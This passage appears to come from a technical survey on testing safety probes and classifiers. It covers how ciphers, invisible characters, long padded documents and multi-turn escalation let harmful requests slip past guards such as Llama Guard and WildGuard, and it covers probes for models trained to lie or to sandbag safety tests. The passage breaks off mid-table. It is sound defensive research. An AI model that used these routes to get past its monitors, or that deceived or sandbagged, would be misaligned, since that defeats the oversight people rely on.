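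Most of these results are probably false positives. The classifiers output only verdicts, so the researchers asked a related general-purpose model to write out the decoded text in each case. The Llama model never succeeded with 12 of the 19 encodings, and the Mistral model used for WildGuard never succeeded with 14. If the classifiers have the same limits, WildGuard could decode at most 5 encodings and the other classifier at most 7, so at least 7 of WildGuard's 12 passes and 10 of the other classifier's 17 were false positives.

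Prompt length was one cause, since the harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Ranking prompts by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, and encoding a text doesn't remove this difference. The researchers therefore repeated the test but swapped labels only between prompts of similar length, so that the shuffled data kept the relationship between length and harm. Six encodings passed this test for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard.

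The next control set a minimum AUROC. The probes scored somewhat above chance on encodings that the related model could not decode at all, presumably because of surface features. The researchers took the average AUROC over these undecodable encodings, added two standard deviations, and required every other encoding to exceed the result. Four encodings remained for each classifier. Because the threshold was calculated from the undecodable encodings' own scores, it was almost bound to exclude them, so their absence afterwards is not independent evidence that the control works.

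The researchers had also fitted the probe on plain versions of the same prompts they encoded for testing. The probe could therefore match an encoded prompt to its plain version and repeat the learned label without detecting harm. To prevent this, the researchers fitted the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. Three encodings remained for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard.

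| Control | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional permutation test | 17 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Labels swapped only between prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum AUROC from undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Separate prompts for fitting and testing | 3 | 4 |

The minimum AUROC couldn't have revealed the memory problem, because a probe can recognise a familiar prompt only if the encoding leaves it recognisable to the model. Memory of the prompts added 0.15 to 0.24 to AUROC in seven combinations of classifier and surface encoding, but at most 0.05 on the undecodable encodings that set the minimum. Balani and Panda's translation test had the same overlap in prompts, and these figures give an idea of how much it can inflate a result.

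For Llama Guard, this last step removed one encoding, which had an AUROC of 0.706, just under the required 0.707. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.79 across the random splits, so the data don't show whether it meets the threshold. The researchers moved it to "unmeasured".

### How a 77% failure rate turned out to be an artefact

In the first analysis, Llama Guard appeared to decode 77% of the harmful prompts in one letter-shift cipher and block none of them. This result, which would have been the study's main finding, passed the permutation test even after length matching, with the lowest p-value possible from 200 shuffles.

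But the related Llama model couldn't decode any prompts in that cipher. The probe's AUROC was also only a few thousandths above the minimum set by the undecodable encodings. The probe was almost certainly responding to surface features of the ciphertext that happened to differ between the two sets of prompts. WildGuard had three similar results, with apparent rates of 66% to 76%, and the related Mistral model couldn't decode any of those encodings either.

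The outcome definitions make such errors likely. The share of prompts counted as decoded but not blocked is roughly the share the probe marks as decoded multiplied by the share the classifier lets through. If the classifier blocks nothing, every prompt the probe wrongly marks as decoded counts as decoded but not blocked. A high decoding rate with a block rate of exactly zero is therefore suspicious.

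### What remained after the controls

Besides the controls on the probe, the researchers ran one on the classifiers' verdicts, because a classifier might react to the sentence announcing that the text is encoded. They put the same sentence before plain prompts and measured how many harmless ones each classifier blocked. For one surface encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain prompts but only 25 of 100 encoded harmful ones. Its verdicts for that encoding were a poor measure of harm, so the researchers removed the encoding, which had shown an apparent failure rate of 56%.

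Three encodings remained for each classifier. One of them only reorders the words, so the researchers treat it as a control. All figures in the table are per 100 harmful prompts. The last column is a chance level, explained below.

| Classifier | Encoding | Blocked | Decoded but not blocked | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Invisible characters | 83 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Look-alike characters | 92 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
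| Llama Guard 3 | Reordered words | 65 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| WildGuard | Invisible characters | 71 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard | Look-alike characters | 75 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| WildGuard | Reordered words | 73 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

Only the results for invisible characters stayed above zero in at least 95% of the random splits, so *Unread or Unenforced* reports a failure to act on decoded harm for that encoding alone. The failure affected about 8 prompts per 100 for Llama Guard (range 2 to 16) and about 7 for WildGuard (range 2 to 14). These figures had been 17 and 23 before the researchers used separate prompts for fitting and testing.

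The baseline for these counts should be a quarter, not zero, because a quarter of harmless prompts score above the probe's threshold by definition. Even if the harmful prompts that a classifier let through scored no higher than harmless ones, a quarter of them would count as decoded. WildGuard let through 29 prompts with invisible characters, so about 7 would count by chance, and the study found 6.8. Llama Guard let through 17, so about 4 would count by chance, and the study found 8.1.

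The Llama Guard result is therefore weak evidence that the classifier decoded some harmful requests and still passed them, and the WildGuard result is no evidence of this. In the six rows, the probes marked 63% to 79% of all harmful prompts as decoded. At those rates, they would have marked at least 18 of the 29 prompts that WildGuard passed, but they did not detect harm in most of those prompts.

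On the 12 ciphers that rewrite every character or byte, neither classifier blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts. The researchers could not establish for any of these ciphers whether the classifier had decoded the text, so the near-total failures remain unexplained. The low block rates do show that neither classifier flags text merely because it is encoded. The direct measure of this, "blocked without decoding", was at most 1 per 100 in the six rows above, where the researchers used a looser threshold and a probe that had seen the test prompts. With the usual threshold and separate prompts, it was between 7 and 26 per 100.

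All of this evidence is correlational. A probe can show that information about harm is present at some layer, but not that the classifier uses it to reach a verdict. To test that, researchers could remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the verdict changes. The paper proposes this experiment but does not carry it out. It also covers only two classifiers and one English collection of prompts.

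### Probes on models fine-tuned with ciphers

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer could use this to teach the model a cipher and train it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. The company's content filter would have only ciphertext to check in the training data. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this threat in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* and trained a linear probe to detect such attacks. The probe reads the fine-tuned model's activations at the last token when a request arrives, rather than inspecting the training data.

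The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each dataset. Some datasets trained the model for harmless tasks, such as answering general questions or predicting what proteins do. Seven others each taught the model to use a cipher and give harmful answers in it. These ciphers included letter substitutions, numeric codes and messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. The researchers trained one probe on activations from several of these models, including four with ciphers, and kept the other three ciphers for testing.

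The table shows how many of the encoded harmful requests each monitor caught. The probe's training included the four ciphers in the middle column, and each fine-tuned model had learned the cipher used in the requests it checked.

| Monitor | Four ciphers used to train the probe | Three other ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 100% | 96.8% to 99.5% |
| A separate Claude model, prompted to look for ciphers | 45.8% to 100% | 80.7% to 100% |
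| The fine-tuned model, prompted to check the request | 87.4% to 99.9% | 88.5% to 99.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% to 0.2% |

The separate Claude model did worst on messages hidden in ordinary text. The probe's highest miss rate, 3.2%, was on a letter substitution similar to two it had trained on. On the models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, the probe was right at least 99.6% of the time.

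These results don't show that the probe detects harm in encoded text, because the benchmark contains no harmless encoded requests. A probe that recognised harm in plain text and also flagged everything encoded would score just as well. Such a probe is possible, since *MIRAGE* (2026) describes probes that detect encoding itself in the activations of AI agents. When trained on eight families of encoding and tested on the ninth, those probes had an average AUROC of at least 0.997 for seven of eight models.

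This explanation also fits another of Youstra and colleagues' findings, that a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on ciphers but improved dramatically once its training data included a single family of ciphers. They interpret this as the probe learning a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the cipher. It could equally have learned that ciphertext is always harmful, since all the ciphertext in its training data was. They also found that each of 100 mutually perpendicular directions could separate the two classes almost perfectly. They conclude that harm occupies many dimensions, but the same result could also occur if the classes differed in several other ways, including the presence of a cipher.

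The poor result for plain-text training seems to conflict with the results of He and colleagues, whose probes worked on ciphers as soon as the model had learned them. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Youstra and colleagues measured accuracy rather than AUROC, so a shift in scores could have lowered their results. Their models had also learned to comply with harmful requests, so a probe that partly detects whether the model is about to refuse would have lost some of its signal. The probes of He and colleagues were trained partly on attacks that disguise the model's output, which may have helped them work on unusual text.

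Detecting harm may also require less understanding than answering a question, so a model that fails a reasoning test in some encoding may still represent enough of a message for a probe to work. Youstra and colleagues found that 8-billion-parameter models reasoned poorly in a cipher even after fine-tuning, and that the gap in performance between plain and encoded text was smaller in larger models. Yet the probes of He and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with the same type of cipher, also on an 8-billion-parameter model.

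A company can also examine the fine-tuning job as a whole. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that inspect the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. The agents detected several kinds of attack, including some that used ciphers, but caught only about half of the malicious jobs at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Designing a test with encoded text

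Luo and colleagues' experiment showed that a test on encoded text needs harmless messages in every encoding, including some hard negatives. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for AI agents, has a useful approach to this, pairing a risky request with a harmless one in a similar format for each type of disguise.

The tester should then measure whether the model can read each encoding by asking it to write out the decoded text. Harmless messages are best for this, since a model may refuse to repeat harmful ones. The scoring has to allow for small errors. *Unread or Unenforced* at first accepted only exact matches, which counted genuine decodings as failures.

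Combining this with the probe's AUROC on encoded text, using prompts that the probe was not trained on, narrows down the cause of a miss:

| Model can write out the message | Probe separates harmful from harmless encoded text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any remaining misses come from the threshold |
| Yes | No | The harm lies along another direction, or at a layer or token the probe doesn't read |
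| No | No | The model probably can't read the text, so changing the probe won't help |
| No | Yes | The probe may be using length or another surface feature |

None of these explanations is certain. In the second case, the model may decode the message only while writing it out, so a probe on the response could succeed where a probe on the request fails. In the last case, the model may represent the general topic without being able to reproduce the text. Comparing the AUROC with the values for other undecodable encodings, as in *Unread or Unenforced*, helps rule out surface features as the explanation.

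### Decoding text before classifying it

If the model being probed can't read an encoding, the operator can decode the text first. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, added a decoding step to Llama Guard. It recognises and reverses a byte encoding and a letter-shift cipher, and translates Zulu into English. They also fine-tuned the classifier on 940 disguised harmful prompts. The table shows the share of harmful prompts it blocked:

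| Disguise | Llama Guard | With decoding and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Byte encoding | 2.6% | 98.7% |
| Letter-shift cipher | 4.8% | 84.9% |
| Zulu translation | 32.7% | 76.3% |

The full test covered ten kinds of disguise in equal numbers, and the decoding step addresses only three of them. Decoding alone raised the overall block rate from 57.7% to 76.2%. If decoding had no effect on the other seven, the average block rate on these three must have risen from 13% to about 75%. Llama Guard blocked 82% of the same harmful prompts when they were not disguised, so decoding reversed most of the drop caused by the disguises.

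Fine-tuning without decoding did even better, with an overall block rate of 92.3%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning to block text that looks encoded. To reach that average, the classifier must have blocked more than 60% of the prompts in the byte encoding and the letter-shift cipher, even if it blocked every prompt in the other eight groups. Yet other tests found that Llama models of this size couldn't read these kinds of encoding. Yang and colleagues didn't encode any of their 2,000 harmless prompts, so their low false-positive rate, about 1% by their reported scores, doesn't show how often the classifier would block harmless encoded text.

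Decoding added about 38 milliseconds, or 11%, to total processing time. The program spent nearly all of that time on the letter-shift cipher, because it tries every possible shift.

An operator can handle look-alike and invisible characters with a simpler step called normalisation, which replaces or removes them. *Baszta* (2026) reports a test of a Polish safety classifier on six kinds of character change. The changes lowered the classifier's average F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalisation recovered 6.9 of the 9 points lost. The researchers acknowledge that their normalisation program reverses changes they made themselves, so it may do less well against changes they did not anticipate.

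Normalisation seems to work best when applied only to incoming text. In experiments with a detector of AI-written text, *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) found that also normalising the training data removed the examples from which the detector learned to handle such characters. Normalisation can also damage legitimate text, because Persian and some other languages use invisible characters in ordinary spelling.

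Fixed decoders cover only the encodings their designers thought of. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), for example, decodes a single byte encoding. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a more flexible method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A language model reads the user's prompt, predicts how the answer might be disguised and writes instructions for decoding it. A second model follows those instructions. The method can handle a code that the user invents and explains in the prompt, but only if the second model can carry out the decoding steps without tools.

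A concept probe needs activations, so a model has to process the decoded text before the probe can score it. Giving the answering model only the decoded text adds no computation, but it can break tasks in which the user needs the original characters, such as debugging a file. Otherwise, the operator has to run the model a second time on the decoded copy, which removes much of the computational advantage of a probe. Restricting the second run to messages that a decoder has recognised reduces the added computation. The operator then needs to check the threshold on harmless decoded messages, because decoded code, data and log files may score differently from ordinary conversation.

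## Testing on long documents and long conversations

A probe can miss a harmful request in plain English if enough harmless text surrounds it. This depends largely on the probe's pooling rule, which combines token scores into one score for the whole text.

### Four pooling rules

Suppose a text has *n* tokens and the probe gives token *j* the score *s*<sub>*j*</sub>. Mean pooling averages the scores:

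mean = (1/*n*) Σ *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead:

attention = Σ *a*<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>, where *a*<sub>*j*</sub> = exp(*m*<sub>*j*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> exp(*m*<sub>*k*</sub>)

The probe computes *m*<sub>*j*</sub> from the token's activation with a second set of learned weights, so it can learn during training which tokens matter. This computation is separate from the attention inside the language model.

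Maximum pooling uses the highest token score. Rolling-window pooling, which McKenzie and colleagues introduced for probes, averages every run of *w* consecutive tokens and uses the highest average:

maximum = max<sub>*j*</sub> *s*<sub>*j*</sub>

rolling window = max<sub>*t*</sub> (1/*w*)(*s*<sub>*t*−*w*+1</sub> + … + *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

Suppose a probe flags a text when its mean token score is above 0. A harmful request contains 20 consecutive tokens that score 5, and every other token scores −1. In a 100-token prompt the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = 0.2, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token document the mean is (100 − 9,980)/10,000, or about −0.99, so the probe misses the same request. For a text of *n* tokens the mean is 120/*n* − 1, which falls below the threshold once the text is longer than 120 tokens.

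For the attention probe, suppose *m*<sub>*j*</sub> is 6 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest, so that each harmful token has about 400 times the weight of a harmless one. The scores are then:

| Pooling rule | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 4.9 | 1.7 | −0.95 |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rolling window of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

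The attention probe works on much longer texts than averaging over tokens does. But its weights always sum to one, so 900,000 harmless tokens eventually outweigh 20 harmful ones.

### Resetting the threshold after dilution

With mean pooling, adding the harmful tokens to a 10,000-token document raises its score by only 0.012. Lowering the threshold helps only if harmless documents of the same length have almost identical scores. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC is about 0.57, so no threshold separates harmful documents from harmless ones well.

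*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests a reset threshold on harmful prompts padded with harmless sentences. As the researchers added sentences, the mean score settled near 0, the average score of the added sentences. A threshold of −18, which gave 1% false positives on harmless prompts, still flagged every harmful prompt after 256 added sentences. It would presumably also flag a document made up only of those sentences, since that document would score about 0 too. A tester can check this by scoring the surrounding text without the harmful request.

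The paper's other fix gives almost no weight to low-scoring tokens. With this fix, the score stayed at 57 after 256 added sentences, well above the threshold of 6 that gave the same false-positive rate.

### False alarms from the highest score

Maximum pooling avoids dilution, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a chance *p* of crossing the threshold, a harmless text of *n* tokens triggers an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, that probability is 0.5% for a 500-token prompt and 99.99% for a 900,000-token document. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so false alarms cluster and the rate for a document would be lower.

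To bring the rate for the long document down to 1%, *p* would have to fall to about one in 90 million. If harmless scores were normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the threshold would have to rise from 3.3 to 4.6, and the probe would still catch tokens that score 5. Maximum pooling fails when a few harmless tokens, perhaps technical terms with dangerous associations, score far higher than a normal distribution predicts.

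Averaging probe scores over a rolling window reduces the effect of isolated harmless tokens that score high. If one harmless token scores 5 and the nine around it score −1, the ten-token average is only −0.4, while ten consecutive tokens from a harmful request that each score 5 average 5. But averaging can also dilute the signal if a text's high-scoring tokens are far apart.

The best way to combine scores depends on how the evidence is distributed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares ways to combine scores from the steps of an AI agent's work. Taking the maximum score was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. It did well when one step, such as giving up, revealed the failure. Averaging the three highest scores worked better on arithmetic problems, where a mistake slightly affected several steps.

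*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies false statements in long answers. Max pooling had the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. With one model, its lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 points when the length limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The prompts and the share of false answers also differed between the two limits, so length may not explain the whole increase.

### Prompts of up to a million tokens

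Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on prompts near the maximum length Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts. They added whole code repositories before or after harmless coding requests from users, producing prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks contained a harmful cybersecurity request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The training data consisted of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. Most of the probes were trained without any long documents. The researchers also chose each threshold on short prompts, using the weighted error described earlier.

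Most of the probes first passed each activation through a small neural network. The selected probe took an attention-weighted average within each rolling ten-token window. The maximum-based probes had several heads, each with its own set of weights. These probes used the highest-scoring token for each head and added up the results.

The table shows the main results, with a prompted language model for comparison:

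| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% |
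| Rolling-window attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Maximum-based probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 3.28% |
| Maximum-based probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% | 9.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The long-document results follow the pattern in the worked example. The linear probe with mean pooling missed almost every long attack, and the plain attention probe, trained only on short texts, missed 88%. The 20-head maximum missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. It flagged only 1.1% of short ordinary prompts, so a test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

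Training the attention probe on long texts also solved the problem, but took 22 times the resources. If a model's activations have 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt take up about 7 gigabytes. In the experiment, the long prompts' activations did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out during training.

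The two best solutions performed nearly equally on this test, and the selected probe may be as good as the attention probe trained on long texts. The percentages suggest that the test included 231 long attacks, of which the selected probe missed 7. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6% for its miss rate, which includes the attention probe's 1.34%.

The thresholds came from short prompts, so the table doesn't show how well each probe would do with a threshold set on long ones. Such a threshold might greatly reduce the false alarms of the maximum-based probes but add some misses. The results also combine all three positions of the harmful request. All the surrounding text is code, and harmless contracts or medical records could score differently.

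Results can also vary between training runs. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the run with the lowest error on the validation data. One design, which used rolling windows in training and the maximum at test time, had a slightly lower overall error than the probe they selected, but they did not choose it because its results varied much more between runs.

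### Requiring several high-scoring windows

He and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms from isolated terms by requiring more sustained evidence. Their probe averages token scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, it scores an exchange by the average of its *K* highest-scoring windows, with *K* = 8. The training loss is

loss = classification loss + λ · (1 − *y*) · variance,

where *y* is 1 for harmful exchanges and 0 for harmless ones. The last term penalises variation among window scores, with more weight on the higher ones, but only in harmless exchanges. Harmful exchanges may contain evidence in several separate places, and applying the penalty to them made detection worse in most tests. While the monitored model is running, the probe tracks a moving average of the window scores rather than looking for the top eight.

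In the earlier example, the eight highest windows of the harmful document average 4.8. A lone harmless token that scores 5 raises the windows containing it to only about −0.6. The windows overlap, so eight adjacent ones cover 23 tokens. The rule therefore requires a run of high scores, but it doesn't require high scores in widely separated parts of a document.

The researchers compared this with an otherwise similar probe that gives the highest-scoring windows more weight in training. On the biological tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AUROC rose from 0.974 to 0.982. They also report a 35.55% gain in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. This probably means percentage points, because the 16.80% gain they report in log-space AUROC is the difference between 65.35% and 82.15%. Log-space AUROC is the average recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

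Most of the gain came from using several windows:

| Training method | Log-space AUROC, biological tests | Log-space AUROC, chemical tests |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the highest windows | 65.35% | 78.93% |
| With the variance penalty | 68.99% | 79.30% |
| Average of the top eight windows | 78.83% | 80.96% |
| Top eight windows with the penalty | 82.15% | 81.68% |

The improvement was much smaller on the chemical tests (2.75 points) and on a general test of high-stakes conversations (0.6 points). The gain in biology also depends heavily on one in-house collection of conversations, where the new method scored 68.29% and the rolling-window design of Kramár and colleagues scored 19.58%. On the other biological collection, the two methods scored 96.00% and 93.41%.

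Using 4 or 16 windows instead of 8 reduced performance. With 16, this was probably because the average included windows with little evidence. The best number may depend on the length of a typical harmful passage. The chemical and biological exchanges averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform on a document 300 times as long.

It also does not eliminate false alarms from long technical conversations. An expert discussion or a conversation about strategy in a computer game about spreading a disease can contain a long run of high-scoring terms. He and colleagues suggest that a detector may need to combine evidence from short passages with some representation of the whole conversation.

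### Evidence that fades before the last token

A probe that reads only the last token can miss evidence from earlier in the text. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless requests. The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% when the same requests appeared inside other material, such as role-play instructions.

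Doda applied the probes to every token to see where the signal was lost. An automated search located the original request in 279 of the 696 missed prompts. In all 279, the score was above the threshold at the request's tokens but below it at the last token.

That finding is weaker than it looks because a high score in the middle of a prompt is poor evidence of harm. When Doda used the highest score from any token, the probes flagged every harmful prompt but also every harmless prompt from XSTest. On Llama, the harmless prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.229 at the last token. This may be because the probes learned only from last-token activations. A better control would place harmless requests in the same surrounding text and compare scores at the request's tokens.

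Doda then tested whether the whole sequence of activations was more informative. The method first compresses each activation to 64 numbers. It fits one statistical model to the sequences from plain harmful prompts and another to those from harmless prompts. Each is a hidden Markov model, which treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, that produce different activations. The score for a text of *T* tokens is

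score = (1/*T*)[log *p*(sequence | harmful) − log *p*(sequence | harmless)].

The table compares this with the last-token probe:

| Model | Last token: embedded requests caught | Last token: XSTest flagged | Sequence: embedded requests caught | Sequence: XSTest flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

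The sequence method caught 90% to 95% of the requests the last-token probe had missed, and it raised fewer false alarms. But the embedded requests differ from XSTest prompts in form as well as in harmfulness. The test included no harmless requests in the same surroundings, so it can't show whether the method detects the request or the unusual text around it. The score also averages over all tokens, so a long document could dilute it. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor.

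*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* also suggests that earlier tokens carry useful evidence. It describes the signal that a model will refuse as a changing pattern across middle layers and important tokens in the request, rather than a property of the last position alone.

Fading may result from dilution inside the model. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested 15 safety classifiers. They placed harmful texts inside passages from Wikipedia, and separately repeated harmful texts until they reached the same lengths. Average recall fell in both cases, but much more with the harmless passages:

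| Text | 256 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text among harmless passages | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Harmful text repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% |

The share of harmful text therefore mattered more than length. Repetition may also make harm more obvious, in which case the second row understates the effect of length. In six of the classifiers, Chen and colleagues measured attention from the final token, where the model classifies the input, to the harmful text. This attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 over the same range of lengths when harmless passages surrounded the harmful text.

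Like these classifiers, which aren't concept probes, a last-token probe depends on attention to carry information from the request to the last token. If less of that information arrives, a different pooling rule can help only if the probe also reads earlier tokens.

An operator can instead divide a document into chunks and classify each one. Chen and colleagues tested this along with a method for strengthening attention to harmful text, and chunking raised the six classifiers' average performance by 22% across five benchmarks. Using chunks with a probe means the model has to process them separately, in addition to processing the whole document for its answer. Each chunk also adds another chance of a false alarm, as each token does with maximum pooling.

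A large context window, the amount of text a model can accept, does not prevent dilution. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a text-based detector that missed attacks spread across the logs of AI agents, though the longest logs filled only 13% of its context window. Selecting a small part of each log before running the detector restored its recall.

### Conversations with several turns

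A probe that detects attacks in long texts can still miss attacks that develop over a conversation. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe trained on long texts missed almost no long attacks but missed 29% of multi-turn attacks. These were synthetic conversations that began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious over several turns. The hard negatives discussed similar topics without becoming malicious.

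Every probe that flagged less than 2% of harmless long prompts missed at least 22% of the multi-turn attacks. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5% of the attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, missed 14% of the attacks and flagged 20% of the hard negatives, so the difficulty is partly in the task itself.

The training data is another likely cause, since only 41 of its 3,175 examples were multi-turn attacks. The thresholds also came from single-turn prompts. Pooling may matter too, because pooling over a short window detects strong evidence in one place, while a conversation may become harmful only when several turns are combined. The tests don't separate these explanations. The false-positive rates are also rough because, judging by the percentages, there were apparently only 61 harmless conversations.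 The selected probe's rate of 11.5% would then be 7 conversations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%.

Later turns can also change the direction that represents a concept. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studies probes that detect whether a question lacks information needed to answer it. For three of four models, probes trained on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55, near or below chance, on conversations in which users supplied information over several turns. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early, usually by one or two turns.

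Refitting the probes on conversations raised AUROC to between 0.925 and 0.935, and the new direction was 57 to 81 degrees away from the directions for single questions. But a simple baseline that used only how far through the conversation each turn was came within 0.02 AUROC of the refitted probes. The probes may therefore have learned to estimate how close the conversation was to its end. A tester who refits a probe on conversations should compare it with a baseline like this.

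A direction can even reverse during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction for Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions about basic science and the model's identity. They then measured

margin = Σ [score(question, correct answer) − score(question, incorrect answer)].

The margin started out positive, but during a conversation about whether the model was conscious, it became negative for questions on that subject. The probe then scored the incorrect answers as more factual than the correct ones. The same happened in a conversation where the model made spiritual claims about chakras. The margin for general science questions stayed positive in both conversations, so a tester who used only those questions would not have noticed the change.

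Replaying a script the model had not written had the same kind of effect, while a text clearly presented as science fiction had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that the conversation implies. If so, the probe might correctly detect what the model treats as true within that role, even though the answers are false. Whether this counts as a miss depends on whether the probe is meant to detect false statements or statements the model treats as false. In either case, no pooling rule or new threshold can correct a probe whose direction has reversed for only some subjects.

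The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) processes conversations in two stages. One network computes a compact representation of each turn, and a second combines these representations and can look back at details within a turn. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had an F1 of 0.939, 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and half the false-positive rate. It works on text rather than on another model's activations, but a probe could use a similar design.

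### Designing tests for length and turns

To measure dilution, a tester can place the same harmful request at the beginning, middle and end of documents of increasing length. Each document needs a matching version with a harmless request in the same place, so that the surrounding text doesn't predict the label. The tester should report recall and false positives separately for each length and position.

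The harmless texts used to set the threshold should have the same range of lengths as real traffic, or an operator can set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. The 299 harmless texts needed for a 1% false-positive rate contain about 270 million tokens if each is 900,000 tokens long, so testing very long documents takes a lot of computation even when the probe itself adds little.

For conversations, the tester should also record the turn at which the probe first flags harm and compare it with the turn at which human readers first consider the conversation harmful. A test that scores whole conversations would count a probe as successful even if it flagged an attack only at the final turn, when the model may already have answered several harmful requests.

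## Testing probes for deception

Lies are harder to label than harmful requests, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. To measure how many lies a probe misses, a tester therefore needs evidence of what the model believed when it answered.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of model organisms that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned an automatic response with no belief behind it. One earlier organism, trained to hide its belief that the user is female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in tasks where gender mattered.

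Cooney and colleagues trained 13 new model organisms that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. To check that the belief extended beyond the training data, they gave some of them tasks that use it indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French when the endings depend on the user's gender. The organisms used the intended gender in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with another. This approach is limited because showing that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so testers can only build test lies that some other method can already detect. Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds for the shortage of reliable examples and judged them valuable but insufficient on their own.

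### Lies told on instruction

Most deception probes are trained on data in which the model is told to lie, which avoids the question of what it believes. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) set this pattern, with training pairs much like those used for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The same unfinished factual statement follows two system prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell which prompt preceded the statement.

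In 2025, this simple probe detected when Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests, with AUROCs above 0.96. Its reported recall was at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2%, which raised the miss rate from at most 4% to about 27%.

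Cooney and colleagues also tested this design on their own organisms, along with a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question, "did you lie in the last message?" They trained a new probe for each organism. The table gives medians, and balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers not flagged:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
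|---|---|---|---|---|
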